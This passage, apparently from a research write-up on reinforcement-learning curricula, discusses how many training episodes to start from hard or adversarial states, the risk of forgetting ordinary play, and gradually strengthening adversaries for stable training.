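This does not account for forgetting. Orca did poorly after training only on adversarial patterns, so dropping ordinary starts can be risky, even temporarily. A safer version would raise the share of hard starts to a few percent, check ordinary performance regularly, and lower the share again once the error on hard states stops falling.

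Existing methods adapt other parts of training more often than they adapt the share of hard starts. Chen and Xie kept the restart rate at 50% and changed only which situations the agent practised. They also describe Per-Context Reverse Curricula, which gives the agent more or less help in each situation depending on how often it succeeds there. Ciosek and Whiteson did adapt the share of rare events, but only to make updates less noisy, and they did not consider attackers.

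The difficulty of the starts can also change during training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) trained agents against an adversary that disturbed their observations. With a full-strength adversary from the beginning, three of eight training runs ended with poor policies, compared with a typical two of eight. When the adversary's strength increased gradually, all runs learned stably. For hard starts, the equivalent would be to begin a few moves before the decisive mistake and move the start further back as the program improves.
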